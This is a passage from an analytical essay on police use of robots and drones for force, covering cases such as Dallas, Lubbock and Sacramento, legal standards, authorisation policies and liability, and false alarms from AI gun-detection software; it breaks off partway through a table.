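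Under American law the killing was almost certainly justified. Johnson had murdered five people, was armed and kept threatening to kill more, which easily meets the standard in *Garner*. It is less clear that the killing was strictly unavoidable, as the UN Basic Principles require for an intentional killing. Brown exaggerated when he said there was "no other option", but every alternative would have left officers exposed for longer, with no end in sight, to a man who had already shot more than a dozen people. Most police chiefs would probably have made the same choice.

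Critics mainly worried about the precedent for later cases. The Dallas Observer later quoted the law professor Elizabeth Joh as saying that "extreme emergencies shouldn't define the scope of more ordinary situations". A chief facing a lone man with a pistol in an empty house could use Brown's reasoning almost word for word, because sending officers in would be dangerous there too. Dallas was different because of the number of people Johnson had shot and his refusal to stop, not because of the robot or the barricade.

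Gordon's account mentions no warning about the bomb, and a warning would have let Johnson move or shoot the robot. But the police had used a conversation as cover for a killing, which could also make future negotiations harder. In 2015 the California Highway Patrol used a robot to deliver a pizza to a man with a knife on an overpass, and he came down. Popular Science's *Armed police robots will be a threat to public safety. Here's why* argues that such deliveries become harder once people know that a robot might be there to kill them.

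### Explosives meant for walls and doors

Police in Maine have used robots to deliver explosives at least twice, both times to open up a building. In June 2018, according to Har and Lauer's *Police can now legally use killer robots* (2022), police in the small town of Dixmont meant to knock down an outside wall of a house where a man was holding out, but the charge brought down the roof. Police then shot the man twice. He survived and pleaded no contest to reckless conduct with a firearm. He also sued over the explosives, and the state settled.

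In April 2020 a smaller charge blew the door off another house. The suspect came out and fired a weapon, and police shot him dead.

The police did not intend the explosion to hurt anyone in either case, so these robots were not "armed" in the usual sense. Yet both men were shot, one fatally. The explosions may have led to the gunfire by forcing a confrontation, or the men might have fought no matter what the police did. The official reviews did not help settle the question, because the report on the 2020 death covered only the gunfire, and the state attorney general's office had still not finished reviewing the 2018 tactics by December 2022.

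Dixmont also shows that police can badly misjudge a blast, even when they only want to make a hole in a wall. In the worst American example, which did not involve a robot, Philadelphia police dropped explosives from a helicopter in 1985 onto a house occupied by the radical group MOVE. The resulting fire killed eleven people, five of them children, and destroyed more than 60 homes.

### Gas and noise in sieges

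Bomb-disposal robots can carry weapons other than explosives. Northrop Grumman, which made the Dallas robot, offered mounts for a gas dispenser, a modified shotgun and 37mm or 40mm launchers. CNN reports that police robots often carry a flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with light and noise. A robot manufacturer told The Intercept (2016) that in 1993, long before the Dallas case, police in Prince George's County, Maryland, used a robot with a water cannon to disarm a suspect hiding in a closet. Such a cannon fires a jet of water to break up bombs, so it could badly injure a person at close range.

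In 2014, police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, used a robot to release a chemical irritant in a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he surrendered. This is probably the most typical way police use force with a robot, and the reason departments treat gas delivery as routine.

News reports make it hard to tell how routinely police use robots to deliver gas, because "police used robots and gas" often means that the robot searched while officers fired the gas. In Levelland, Texas, in 2021, a gunman killed a SWAT commander and wounded four other people. Robots entered the house and gas then drove him out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which does not say how the gas got in. CBS News' *Barricaded gunman surrenders after repeatedly firing at SWAT in Irving standoff* lists drones, gas and robots among the equipment police used in another Texas siege, which ended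 without injuries. It does not say that a robot delivered the gas.

In Barnstable, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man shot a state police Spot robot three times and disabled it. Officers then put tear gas into the house themselves and he surrendered, Police Magazine reports. The robot used no force, but it took bullets that might have hit an officer.

Gas can fail to force a person out, however it is delivered. Police in Greensboro, North Carolina, fired gas into a ground-floor apartment 24 times over nine hours, but the man inside did not come out, according to Law Officer, a police news site. They then sent in a robot to find him, and when it stopped working, officers had to go in. A robot could have helped more at the start, by showing whether the gas was reaching him before police fired more.

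### Lubbock, September 2024

The fullest public example of a robot using less-lethal force comes from a Days Inn in Lubbock, Texas. Officers went there on September 18, 2024, to arrest Felix Delarosa, 39, who was wanted for tampering with his electronic monitor while on parole. He shut himself in his room and fired at them, nearly hitting one, and a police sniper shot him. Police knew he still had a gun, so they sent in the regional bomb squad's robot, which teargassed him, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024).

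Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot to stop it from gassing the room, but the operator shook it off and released the gas. KFI says the robot also dodged several of his shots, though he much more likely missed. After a few minutes he crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, as Counter-IED Report's *Texas* describes. The SWAT team then took him to a waiting ambulance. The standoff had lasted nearly two hours. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated assault against a public servant.

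The use of gas is fairly easy to defend. Delarosa had fired at police and still had the gun, and the likely alternatives were to send officers through the door or to shoot him again. The gas plausibly replaced more dangerous force, though police could also have waited.

Driving the robot over him is harder to judge. By then he was on the ground outside, wounded and tear-gassed. If he still had the gun, or police couldn't tell, pinning him for a few seconds may have kept officers from shooting. If he was unarmed, the robot put heavy weight on a man with a bullet wound when officers were close enough to handcuff him. The operator could not feel how hard the robot was pressing. The public evidence does not show which of these happened, or whether the robot injured him.

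Nobody seems to have reviewed the manoeuvre publicly. Much of the coverage treated it as a joke. The local radio station KFYO called the robot "the Mars Rover", and The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* described an "almost comical turn". If an officer had driven a vehicle of the same weight onto a wounded man, reporters would surely have asked whether it was justified.

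### Taking the weapon away

A robot can also end a standoff without hurting anyone. On September 8, 2016, two months after Dallas, Los Angeles County deputies were looking for Brock Ray Bunge, whom they suspected of attempted murder and robbery. He lay in a dark field near Lancaster, behind an earth bank covered in plants and wire fencing, and for six hours he refused to come out.

Deputies shouted at the suspect through loudspeakers while a remote-controlled robot came up from behind. His rifle was lying at his feet, according to LA Weekly. The robot took it away without his noticing, then came back and pulled off the fencing. He looked up, saw that he was exposed and the gun was gone, and surrendered. LAist's *Robot Helps Sheriff's Deputies Snatch Gun From Armed Suspect* quotes Captain Jack Ewell of the sheriff's department as saying that the suspect "never knew it happened".

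The robot had an arm but no weapon. The method needed luck, because the rifle was out of Bunge's hands, it was dark and he was looking the other way. If he had turned round, he might have grabbed the rifle and started shooting. Police would then have lost a robot, but a deputy sent to take the rifle could have been killed. The method would not have worked in Dallas, where Johnson was holding his rifle and watching the hallway.

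A drone similarly disarmed a man in Sacramento County, California, on June 18, 2026. Sheriff's deputies were looking for the man, who was wanted for a parole violation and had reportedly been seen with a gun. They found him on the floor of a cluttered garage with a knife in his hand. The pilot attached a strong magnet to the drone, flew it to the man's hand and carried off the knife, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. The sheriff's office called this a national first and released a video of it set to the theme from *Mission: Impossible*.

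According to Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*, the man appeared to be unconscious. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that once the drone had taken the knife, its team concluded that he had an altered level of consciousness and was not lying in ambush. Deputies then sent in a four-legged robot to clear debris, followed by a police dog, which bit him. The bite was minor, but it was the only reported injury, and it came after the robots had removed the visible weapon. He could still have had the gun, since one of his hands was hidden, but a barely conscious person needs medical help more than a police dog.

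### Israel, India and China

Security forces outside the United States have used remote-controlled weapons on crowds, but American police have not used robots this way. In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds. Software helps it track targets, while a soldier decides whether to fire. The army called the installation a crowd-control trial and said it would not use live ammunition.

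The turret in Hebron got most of the attention, but the clearest reports of one firing at people come from Al-Aroub, a nearby refugee camp. Witnesses there told the Associated Press in November 2022 that turrets on a watchtower had fired tear gas and sponge-tipped rounds at young Palestinians throwing stones and firebombs. Israel says the system saves lives on both sides because soldiers can stay far enough away not to feel threatened. Residents fear the turrets will be misused, with nobody they can see to hold responsible. No independent count of shots or injuries seems to exist, so neither Israel's claim nor the residents' fear can be checked. The turrets are fixed in place and soldiers operate them under military rule, so they are at most a partial guide to police robots.

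In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching from Punjab to Delhi to demand guaranteed minimum prices for their crops. Police stopped the farmers at the border between Punjab and Haryana. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' propellers. Officials in Punjab objected that Haryana's drones had crossed into their state. Police on the ground also fired gas and rubber pellets, so it is hard to say how many injuries the drones caused.

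The best-known death of the protest was that of Shubhkaran Singh, a young farmer who died of a head wound from pellets at another border crossing. Nobody has blamed a drone for the wound. A court ordered an inquiry into his death, led by a retired judge, but the drones do not seem to have had any comparable review. The gas they dropped would have drifted over everyone below, including people who were only marching.

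Two Chinese patrol robots have been presented as able to use force on people, but there appears to be no confirmed case of either shocking, netting or gassing a suspect. In 2016 a military university unveiled AnBot, an egg-shaped robot with an electric-shock device for riot control that a remote operator could trigger. It later patrolled Shenzhen's airport. In late 2024 a 125 kg spherical robot built to chase suspects joined police patrols in Wenzhou. Its maker advertises attachments that fire nets or tear gas, and promotional videos show it catching people.

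Writers tend not to distinguish between robots that carry weapons and robots that have used them on people. Isaacs and colleagues write that police abroad "have used robots equipped with" pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs, which could describe a robot that carried pepper spray on every patrol and never sprayed anyone. In the United States, companies announced or demonstrated Axon's Taser drone and the Ghost Robotics machine with a firearm, but police are not known to have used either on people.

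### How little these cases can show

There are too few cases to calculate a death or injury rate for any weapon on a robot. Even ten less-lethal uses without a death would be far too few to show that a weapon was safe. The cases are also too different to combine. A case involving a magnet on a drone is no evidence of whether tear gas is safe, and the use of gas in a motel room is only weak evidence of how safe it would be to release it over a crowd.

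The cases that become public are also probably not typical. Los Angeles County invited reporters to see its robot after it took Bunge's rifle, and Sacramento made a video. A police department has much less reason to publicise a robot that gassed an empty room or frightened someone into shooting. Deaths are harder to hide, so the record is probably most complete for killings and least complete for minor injuries and failures. Even published accounts contain mistakes. Fortune wrongly places Johnson in a parking garage, and Isaacs and colleagues call Bunge a hostage-taker, though reports from the time mention no hostage.

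There have been no similar killings since Dallas, so the fear that one bomb would quickly make robotic killing normal has not come true. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer in 2022 that he remembered predictions of doom in the six months after Dallas but had since heard little about robots used in this way. He said that bombs damage buildings and endanger bystanders, so police often have better options. But few sieges resemble Dallas, so police have had few chances to repeat it, and a cheaper or more precise weapon could make such killings more common.

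Better data would not be hard to collect. California already requires police to publish yearly reports on their military-style equipment, and the City of Burbank's report for 2025 summarizes how the city used its SWAT robot. A useful entry would record whether the robot released anything or touched anyone, who approved its use, what injuries followed, and what officers would have done without it. Departments would also have to report when the robot failed.

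## When a robot may use force and who gives the order

The Dallas police reasoned that once the law allowed them to kill Micah Johnson, they could use any weapon to do it, including a bomb on a robot. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, accepted that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional test. But several legal scholars think a robot's operator should have less latitude than an officer on the scene. Their argument runs as follows:

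1. Police have wide latitude to use force largely because they are often in danger and have to decide in a split second.
2. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is not in danger and usually has time to think.
3. The operator should therefore have less latitude.

### Danger, time and latitude

American courts defer to police in large part because officers face danger and must act quickly. *Graham v. Connor* requires judges to allow for split-second decisions, and Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, notes that courts often accept an officer's fear even when it proves mistaken. Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, describes a 2010 case in which an officer mistook a man's slip on ice for an attack and hit him on the head with a flashlight. A federal appeals court found the blow reasonable, partly because it was dark and the weather was bad.

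Courts also defer to police for reasons other than danger. The Supreme Court wants officers to do their jobs vigorously, and police need some powers, such as arrest, even when officers are safe. Removing the danger therefore weakens the case for giving police latitude but doesn't eliminate it.

Being safe is also not the same as having time. A pilot flying a drone at a school gunman is in no danger but may have only seconds to decide. The officers in the Dallas hallway had hours but could have been shot at any moment. Wanebo puts more weight on time, and would have courts ask four questions whenever police had time to think before using deadly force:

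- How long did they have?
- Were less-lethal options available and practical, and did the officers consider them?
- Was the situation stable or changing quickly?
- Did the person pose an imminent threat, or were they only in a position to pose one?

These questions would apply to a police sniper on a roof as much as to a robot's operator.

Asking what alternatives an officer had would change the outcome of some cases. Wanebo imagines a man charging at an officer with a baseball bat from 15 feet away. If she drops a bottle of water, draws her pistol and shoots him, she has probably acted reasonably. The shooting looks much worse if she instead drops a Taser that was already aimed at him and would have stopped him. Many courts would treat the two cases alike, because they ask only whether an officer may shoot a man charging with a bat.

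Wanebo's test covers only deadly force, but most proposals for armed robots involve less-lethal weapons. Isaacs and colleagues offer a broader approach that distinguishes rules that constrain police from rules that empower them. Constraining rules, such as requiring a warrant to search a home, exist to prevent harm. That harm is usually just as bad when police cause it through a robot, so these rules should still apply.

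Many police powers exist to keep officers safe, and these need a new justification when police use a robot. For example, police may pat someone down for weapons during a stop. Isaacs and colleagues report that Simmons (2020), in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, argues that the safety reason hardly applies when an operator conducts the stop from a distance. After an arrest in a home, officers may also search quickly for anyone dangerous, which protects other people in the house as well as the police. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police might do this with a robot only if they have reason to believe someone else is there.

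Under this approach, an operator would have to follow every limit on an ordinary officer's use of force, including the duty to warn where feasible, but would not automatically have the same powers. Lawmakers would first have to decide whether to let robots use force at all.

Supporters of armed robots have reason to accept a stricter standard. If operators decide more calmly because they are safe, it is fair to expect better decisions from them. A department that buys a robot to give its operators more time should not later ask a court to excuse their decision as rushed.

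### Four test cases

Suppose a suspect alone in a house shoots only at the robot. Joh points out that the law values life over property, so if a robot is just property, police may not shoot someone to save it. She leaves open whether robots might one day have some legal protection, as animals do, and whether police could defend one with proportionate nonlethal force. Today's robots don't seem to warrant such protection, since they feel nothing and a department can buy another. Isaacs and colleagues also think that firing at a robot hardly justifies force.

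But the shots still show that the suspect is armed and willing to fire, and a bullet that misses the robot may go through a wall. Johnson fired at the Dallas robot as it approached, according to Wanebo, but the case for killing him rested on the people he had shot and was still threatening to shoot. If a man fires at a robot in an isolated farmhouse while officers are behind cover, police should probably pull the robot back and wait. In a block of flats, they may need to use force to protect the neighbours.

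The operator's safety has the least bearing on whether a robot may use deadly force when a gunman is holding a hostage. Police may use deadly force to protect someone else from an imminent threat of death, and the hostage is in the same danger wherever the operator sits. The operator may also have only a second to act. But the operator cannot claim self-defence. If the gunman turns his weapon from the hostage to the robot, an officer standing there might have to shoot, but the operator may be able to keep talking to him.

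Hostage cases remain difficult even with a less-lethal weapon, because the weapon may fail or hurt the hostage. Wanebo lists an anaesthetic gas among the things a robot could carry instead of a bomb, but also notes that the gas Russian forces used to end the Moscow theatre siege in 2002 killed more than a hundred hostages.

Under *Tennessee v. Garner*, whether police may shoot a fleeing suspect depends mainly on how dangerous the suspect is, not on the officer's own safety. Chasing a burglar with a drone makes him no more dangerous, but it does make him less likely to escape. In *Forrett v. Richardson* (1997), a federal appeals court counted it in the officers' favour that they had not set up an escape-proof cordon when they shot a fleeing burglary suspect. Police with a drone overhead would find it much harder to justify shooting on that ground. In Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating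 Police Robots*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF similarly said that drones could follow cars so that officers need not chase them at high speed.

The argument for giving robots less latitude to use force is most persuasive when a man with a knife is alone in a room. An officer in the doorway may reasonably shoot him if he steps towards the officer. If a robot is there instead, he can hurt someone only if they come in.

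Wanebo illustrates the difference with the death of Laquan McDonald, a 17-year-old in Chicago. In 2014 police followed McDonald for nearly half a mile as he walked with a small folding knife, and they called for a Taser. Another officer, Jason Van Dyke, arrived and shot McDonald 16 times, although McDonald was moving away from the police. A jury convicted Van Dyke of second-degree murder in 2018. Wanebo argues that McDonald was potentially dangerous but not an imminent threat, so police could lawfully have used a Taser on him but not a gun.

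The case for using even a Taser is weaker when a man is alone in a room, because he cannot reach a passer-by, as McDonald could have. Wanting to end the siege is not enough to justify hurting him. The exception is if he starts to cut himself, and it is a hard one, because a shock might save his life but could also make him fall on the knife.

### People who are still in danger

Police can reply that they are usually worried about people other than the operator, such as bystanders, the officers around the building and those who will eventually have to go in, all of whom may be in danger. In Dallas, anyone sent to arrest Johnson would probably have been shot, and he claimed to have planted bombs. Wanebo began the article believing that the killing was an execution in retaliation for the officers' deaths, but concluded that it was reasonable even under the stricter test.

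Danger to bystanders is a good reason for a robot to use force even when its operator is safe. Danger to officers who go in later is a weaker reason, because police often choose when to enter and sometimes whether to enter at all. Almost every siege ends with someone going in, so if this danger were enough, the operator's safety would hardly ever matter. A better rule would count it only when something forces police to enter soon, such as a hostage, a fire or an injured person.

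Waiting has drawbacks. Officers guarding a house can't answer other calls, neighbours can't go home, and the suspect may break out. After many hours, these problems might help justify tear gas against someone who has already shot at people, but they are a poor reason to kill anyone.

EFF also notes that an officer on the scene generally has better information than a remote operator. This is a reason for the operator to be more cautious. An operator who can't tell whether a man is holding a phone or a knife, and who is in no danger from him, should take the time to find out.

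American courts have almost never had to decide when a robot may use force or who may order it. Joh said the existing law "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats", in a comment that Stanford CIS reproduced in *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*. For now, police departments and local politicians write the most specific limits.

### Who may send, arm and fire the robot

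Guariglia told Governing that most US departments have no policy on robots and drones. California requires local approval of policies on military-style equipment, but many approved policies are vague about armed robots. John Lindsay-Poland, who monitors these policies for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, told Fortune (2022) that some departments may presume they have permission.

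A useful policy would specify who may send the robot in, who may put a weapon on it and who may order the weapon's use. It would also cover what happens when the officer whose approval is required can't be reached.

The New York City Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots*, a policy updated on February 4, 2026, covers Spot, which the department calls Digidog, and two smaller robots on tracks. A supervisor from the emergency services unit or the technical assistance unit decides whether a robot is appropriate. A trained operator then controls it by hand and stays at the scene throughout. The department logs where, when and why it used the robot, who operated it and who authorised it.

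The NYPD explicitly prohibits using the robots for crowd control, routine patrol or "immobilizing a vehicle or suspect". Driving a robot onto a man to pin him down, as police did in Lubbock, would therefore break its rules. The main passage on weapons only describes the robots as "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry", but a list of safety instructions later in the document prohibits using them as weapons or to harm someone intentionally.

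Together, these passages amount to a ban on armed robots, so the policy doesn't need to name anyone who could approve force. The NYPD doesn't define "weaponry" or mention tear gas, but using a robot to release gas and drive someone out would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the robots are not for "offensive or enforcement actions".

The ban is easier to change than a law would be, because the department wrote it and plans to describe any additional uses of the robots in an addendum. A 2021 city council bill would have forbidden the NYPD to use, or threaten to use, armed robots. Human Rights Watch, in *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), recommended the bill as a model for other places. Under such a law, a police commissioner who wanted armed robots would first have to persuade the council to change it.

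In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors briefly allowed police to use robots for deadly force if the risk of death to the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available", according to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022). Only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise it, according to the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The statement also ruled out plans to put firearms on the robots, which would have used an explosive charge instead.

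Requiring approval from so high up would probably make robotic force rare and make clear who was responsible. But senior officers may be far from the scene. David Brown, the Dallas chief, decided to approve the bomb on his way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead officers, according to Wanebo. He had to rely on what his team told him. Still, his approval may not have delayed the operation. The team presented its plan at about 12:45 a.m., and the bomb went off just before 1:30.

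San Francisco's policy had another weakness. The department classed an explosive charge as intermediate force unless it seriously injured or killed someone, which nobody can know beforehand. A commander who expected a small charge only to stun a suspect might have thought that the three senior officers did not need to approve it. The rank required to approve a weapon's use should depend on the harm it could do to a person, even if the police expect less.

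Arming a robot should require its own approval, separate from permission to use the weapon. During the 1992 siege at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, federal agents strapped a shotgun to a robot they were using to try to persuade a family to surrender. Wanebo reports that it is unclear whether the robot could fire the gun. Even if it couldn't, the family could hardly have been expected to know that. The agent in charge later called arming the robot an "oversight", according to Wanebo. Such an oversight is less likely if someone has to sign for a weapon before it goes on the robot.

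San Francisco's statement did not provide for a case in which none of the three senior officers could be reached. During a mass shooting, all three may be unreachable for the same reason, such as an overloaded phone network or a meeting they are all attending. This makes the gap more likely to matter than if their absences were independent. If each officer were independently unavailable 10% of the time, all three would be unavailable only 0.1% of the time.

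A sensible rule would bar the use of explosives without approval. Officers at the scene would still have their ordinary power to shoot someone who was about to kill, so they could still save lives. For tear gas or a Taser, authority could pass to the incident commander, who is at the scene and already responsible for the operation. It should not pass to the operator alone, except perhaps to stop an attack already under way.

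### Safeguards for robotic force

Some critics think nobody should have the authority to use force through a robot. In 2016, Stanley accepted that police might be justified in killing someone remotely in an extraordinary case. By the time he wrote *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (2022), he opposed any use of force by robots. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, wants a moratorium. Isaacs, who works there, told Governing that arming robots might one day be appropriate, but that "the evidence isn't there" yet.

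Isaacs and colleagues nevertheless expect some places to allow armed robots, and propose safeguards for them. One is a strong duty to calm the situation before using force, since the operator is not in danger. Police have already used robots to help do this. They have delivered phones with them, and in 2016 police in St Paul, Minnesota, ended a standoff by negotiating through one. The Policing Project, in *Accountability*, adds that a human should conduct any conversation and start by giving their name and agency. That could matter a good deal to a frightened person hearing a voice from a machine.

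A duty to calm things down "where feasible" would probably change little. It would work better if officers had to record what they tried, how long they waited and why they stopped.

Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers could allow robotic force only where less-lethal force would replace lethal force. Under this rule, police could not use a robot to pepper-spray a man sitting alone with a knife, because the spray would not be replacing lethal force. Nor could they have used the Dallas bomb, which was itself lethal.

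The effect of this rule would depend largely on how lawmakers worded it. If it covered anyone police could lawfully shoot, it would include some people they had no intention of shooting. In a siege, for example, officers often can't see the suspect. Limiting the rule to people police were about to shoot would fit the aim better, but a court would have to determine afterwards what the officers had been about to do. The looser wording is easier to enforce and would still prevent a lot of additional use of force.

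The most concrete proposal is a lock that prevents the operator from using the weapon until a supervisor has approved the force and certified that it meets the department's guidelines. In practice, the operator might send a request, and the supervisor would check the video and enter a code. The approval should expire quickly, because a man who was threatening a hostage at 9:00 may have put his gun down by 9:05.

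Adding a second person could also make each person feel less responsible, as it did in Milgram's experiments. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they think calmer judgment may well prevail. One remedy is to give the two people different jobs. The supervisor would decide whether the rules allowed force, and the operator would decide whether it was still necessary at the moment of firing. Unlocking the weapon would then permit the operator to fire without requiring it.

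The lock suits a siege much better than a school shooting. If a drone is supposed to reach a gunman in 15 seconds, a supervisor would almost have to approve the use of force before anyone had seen him.

Finally, Isaacs and colleagues want an independent, public review after every use of force by a robot. The Policing Project would add routine audits by an outside official such as a state attorney general. An audit could reveal problems that a review of one incident would miss, such as a supervisor who approved every request within a few seconds.

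### Recordings and immunity from lawsuits

The NYPD's robots can record video and sound, but the department keeps neither. Its log would show who authorised a robot's use, but not what the operator saw. Keeping no recordings is a defensible way to protect privacy when an unarmed robot searches people's homes, but it would be a serious mistake with an armed robot, because reviewers would need the recordings as evidence.

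Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police could record whole deployments and delete the video after a fixed period unless it related to an investigation. Police would have to release some videos that show the use of force to the public. The Policing Project also wants the robot to log every command automatically.

Even with a complete recording, an injured person may struggle to win damages from the officers. Qualified immunity shields officials from lawsuits over constitutional rights unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. Courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts. In *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), a man sued after police released a dog on him while he was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had forbidden police to release a dog on a suspect who was lying down. A federal appeals court decided that the earlier case was not similar enough.

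Courts have decided hardly any cases about robots, so the first people hurt by each new device could easily lose their lawsuits for lack of precedent. If an officer used a four-legged robot to shock someone who had surrendered, the officer might argue that no court had ever considered a Taser on such a robot. The better answer is that shocking someone who has surrendered is unlawful whether a person or a robot carries the Taser, but a court might not accept that.

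Immunity is also harder to justify for someone who has time to think. In 2021, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas questioned why university officials, who can make calculated choices, should get the same protection as an officer who makes a split-second decision in a dangerous setting. The same question applies to someone operating a robot from a van.

Cities do not have qualified immunity. They are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation, but in *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a single decision by an official with final authority over policy can be enough. Requiring the chief to approve robotic force could make it easier to hold the city liable, if state law gives the chief that authority. This might make chiefs more careful, but it might also tempt cities to let someone more junior approve it instead.

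Police officers seldom pay the damages when people sue them for civil rights violations. Law professor Joanna Schwartz studied dozens of large US police departments and found in 2014 that officers had paid about 0.02% of the money awarded in these lawsuits. Their employers covered nearly all the rest. Discipline, prosecution and losing a job are therefore more likely than a lawsuit to deter an individual operator.

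### Operator, commander or manufacturer

Joh asks whether to blame the robot, its manufacturer, the software engineer or the operator when something goes wrong. Blaming the robot would achieve nothing, since it cannot pay damages and fear of punishment cannot make it more careful. Isaacs and colleagues would divide responsibility between the police and the manufacturer, depending on what went wrong.

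If the robot works as designed and police use it unlawfully, the police are responsible, including any commander who approved the force, just as they would be for misusing a baton. American civil rights law does not make supervisors automatically liable for what their officers do, so a record of who approved the force and what they knew could decide the case. The manufacturer might share the blame if it should have foreseen the misuse and failed to fit a lock that would have prevented it.

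If the weapon goes off by itself, the manufacturer is the more obvious party to sue. Isaacs and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the debate about self-driving cars, that a court would presume the manufacturer was at fault unless the injured person had been careless. The manufacturer could use the robot's data to show otherwise, which is another reason to keep the data.

Police could still be liable for a malfunction if they used the robot for something it was not built to do, as with the bomb in Dallas. They could also be liable for using it where a failure would be especially dangerous. Isaacs and colleagues cite the nearly 400-pound patrol robot that the NYPD put in the Times Square subway station, where people could fall from narrow platforms onto the tracks.

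An accidental shot would probably not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) that a seizure requires police to stop someone by means they intentionally applied. The injured person would usually have to sue for negligence or a defective product under state law instead.

A robot could also cause unexpected harm while carrying out a proper task, for example by injuring bystanders while chasing a robber. Isaacs and colleagues think both the police and the manufacturer should perhaps be liable for this. They also argue that police should bear more liability as their robots become more autonomous, the reverse of the usual proposal for cars. Driving software may be safer than a human driver, but they see no evidence that robots judge people's intentions better than officers do. Making police pay more would discourage them from leaving such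 judgements to a machine.

Because lawsuits will often fail, Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund modelled on the one Congress created in the 1980s for people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers and police departments would pay into it through a tax on each robot, with lower rates for safer designs. Injured people would claim from the fund, so qualified immunity would not apply.

The fund would be most useful when nobody could tell whether the operator, the software or an intruder had fired the weapon. But fair rates would be hard to set. The vaccine programme covers millions of people a year, while police have used force through robots only a handful of times, so regulators would have little evidence for judging which designs were safer. A fund could also let a department settle a claim without explaining what had happened, so it would work best if every payment required a public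 investigation.

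## Whether software may choose a target or fire a weapon

In every American case so far, a person operated the robot and decided when to use force. Software could take over four parts of that job: navigating, flagging a threat, aiming the weapon and firing it. In 2026, police and security robots use software to navigate and flag threats.

Navigation is the most common task that these robots' software performs on its own. The K5 patrols by itself and newer drones fly themselves to emergencies. A navigation error usually causes a collision or a late arrival.

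Security robots also routinely flag what they detect. Isaacs and colleagues describe robots that read number plates, recognise faces, or alert staff to an open window or a person in a restricted area. Gun-detection software mostly uses video from fixed cameras, but the same kind of software could use video from a patrol robot.

Software that helps aim a weapon is rarer. The Israeli turret in Hebron has it, but no American police force appears to have a robot equipped with it.

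No police robot appears to have fired at anyone by itself. The closest case may be a system developed by a German company that released tear gas automatically if someone ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described it in a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly. Such a system needs only a sensor and a timer, not artificial intelligence, and it would gas anyone who triggered it, including a lost child.

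Unlike aiming or firing, flagging only sends a message, but a false message can still lead police to point guns at someone.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches camera images for guns, and it flagged him. Police pulled up and pointed guns at him. His grandfather said there were eight. The officers handcuffed and searched him and found only the empty Doritos packet, The Baltimore Banner reported.

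The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). By 7:06, three safety officials had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported it anyway to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The software mistook the object for a gun, and Omnilert's own reviewers then made the same mistake and passed the image on. School staff recognized the error within two minutes, but their correction reached fewer people than the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that fifteen people received the alert. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the image, which can make a cancellation text easy to miss, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

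The claim also became more certain as it was passed on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun, but the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description leaves out both the software and the cancellation.

An armed robot acting directly on the alert would have been worse. The officials needed a minute or two to cancel the alert, which is quick for people, but a robot already on the site could have used force before they finished checking.

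One simple improvement is to send alerts to fewer people. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends them only to its security team. The head of that team told The Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described phoning parents about toy guns, so he may not count alerts for toy guns as false.

It is still unclear what caused the false alarm. The company blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of his hand. The Baltimore Banner later reported that the inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software analyses objects, not race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still thinks race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because software can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input. To settle whether it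 does, someone would have to compare false alarms between groups.

AI gun detectors also miss guns. A student wounded in a Nashville school shooting is suing Omnilert after its system failed to spot the armed student, according to Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student*. People miss guns too. In Dallas in 2024, a student walked through a school's metal detectors and later shot a classmate, and school police blamed "human error", Education Week (2026) reports.

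### Why most alerts are false

Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even good software can produce a figure like that. Because almost nobody at a school is carrying a gun, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

Suppose 7,000 cameras each record eight people a day for 180 school days, or about 10 million sightings a year, and 20 of those sightings involve a real gun. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of the guns and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless sightings, and that a human reviewer then rejects 95% of the false alerts and keeps all the real ones.

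| | Real gun | No gun | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sightings | 20 | about 10 million | 0.0002% |
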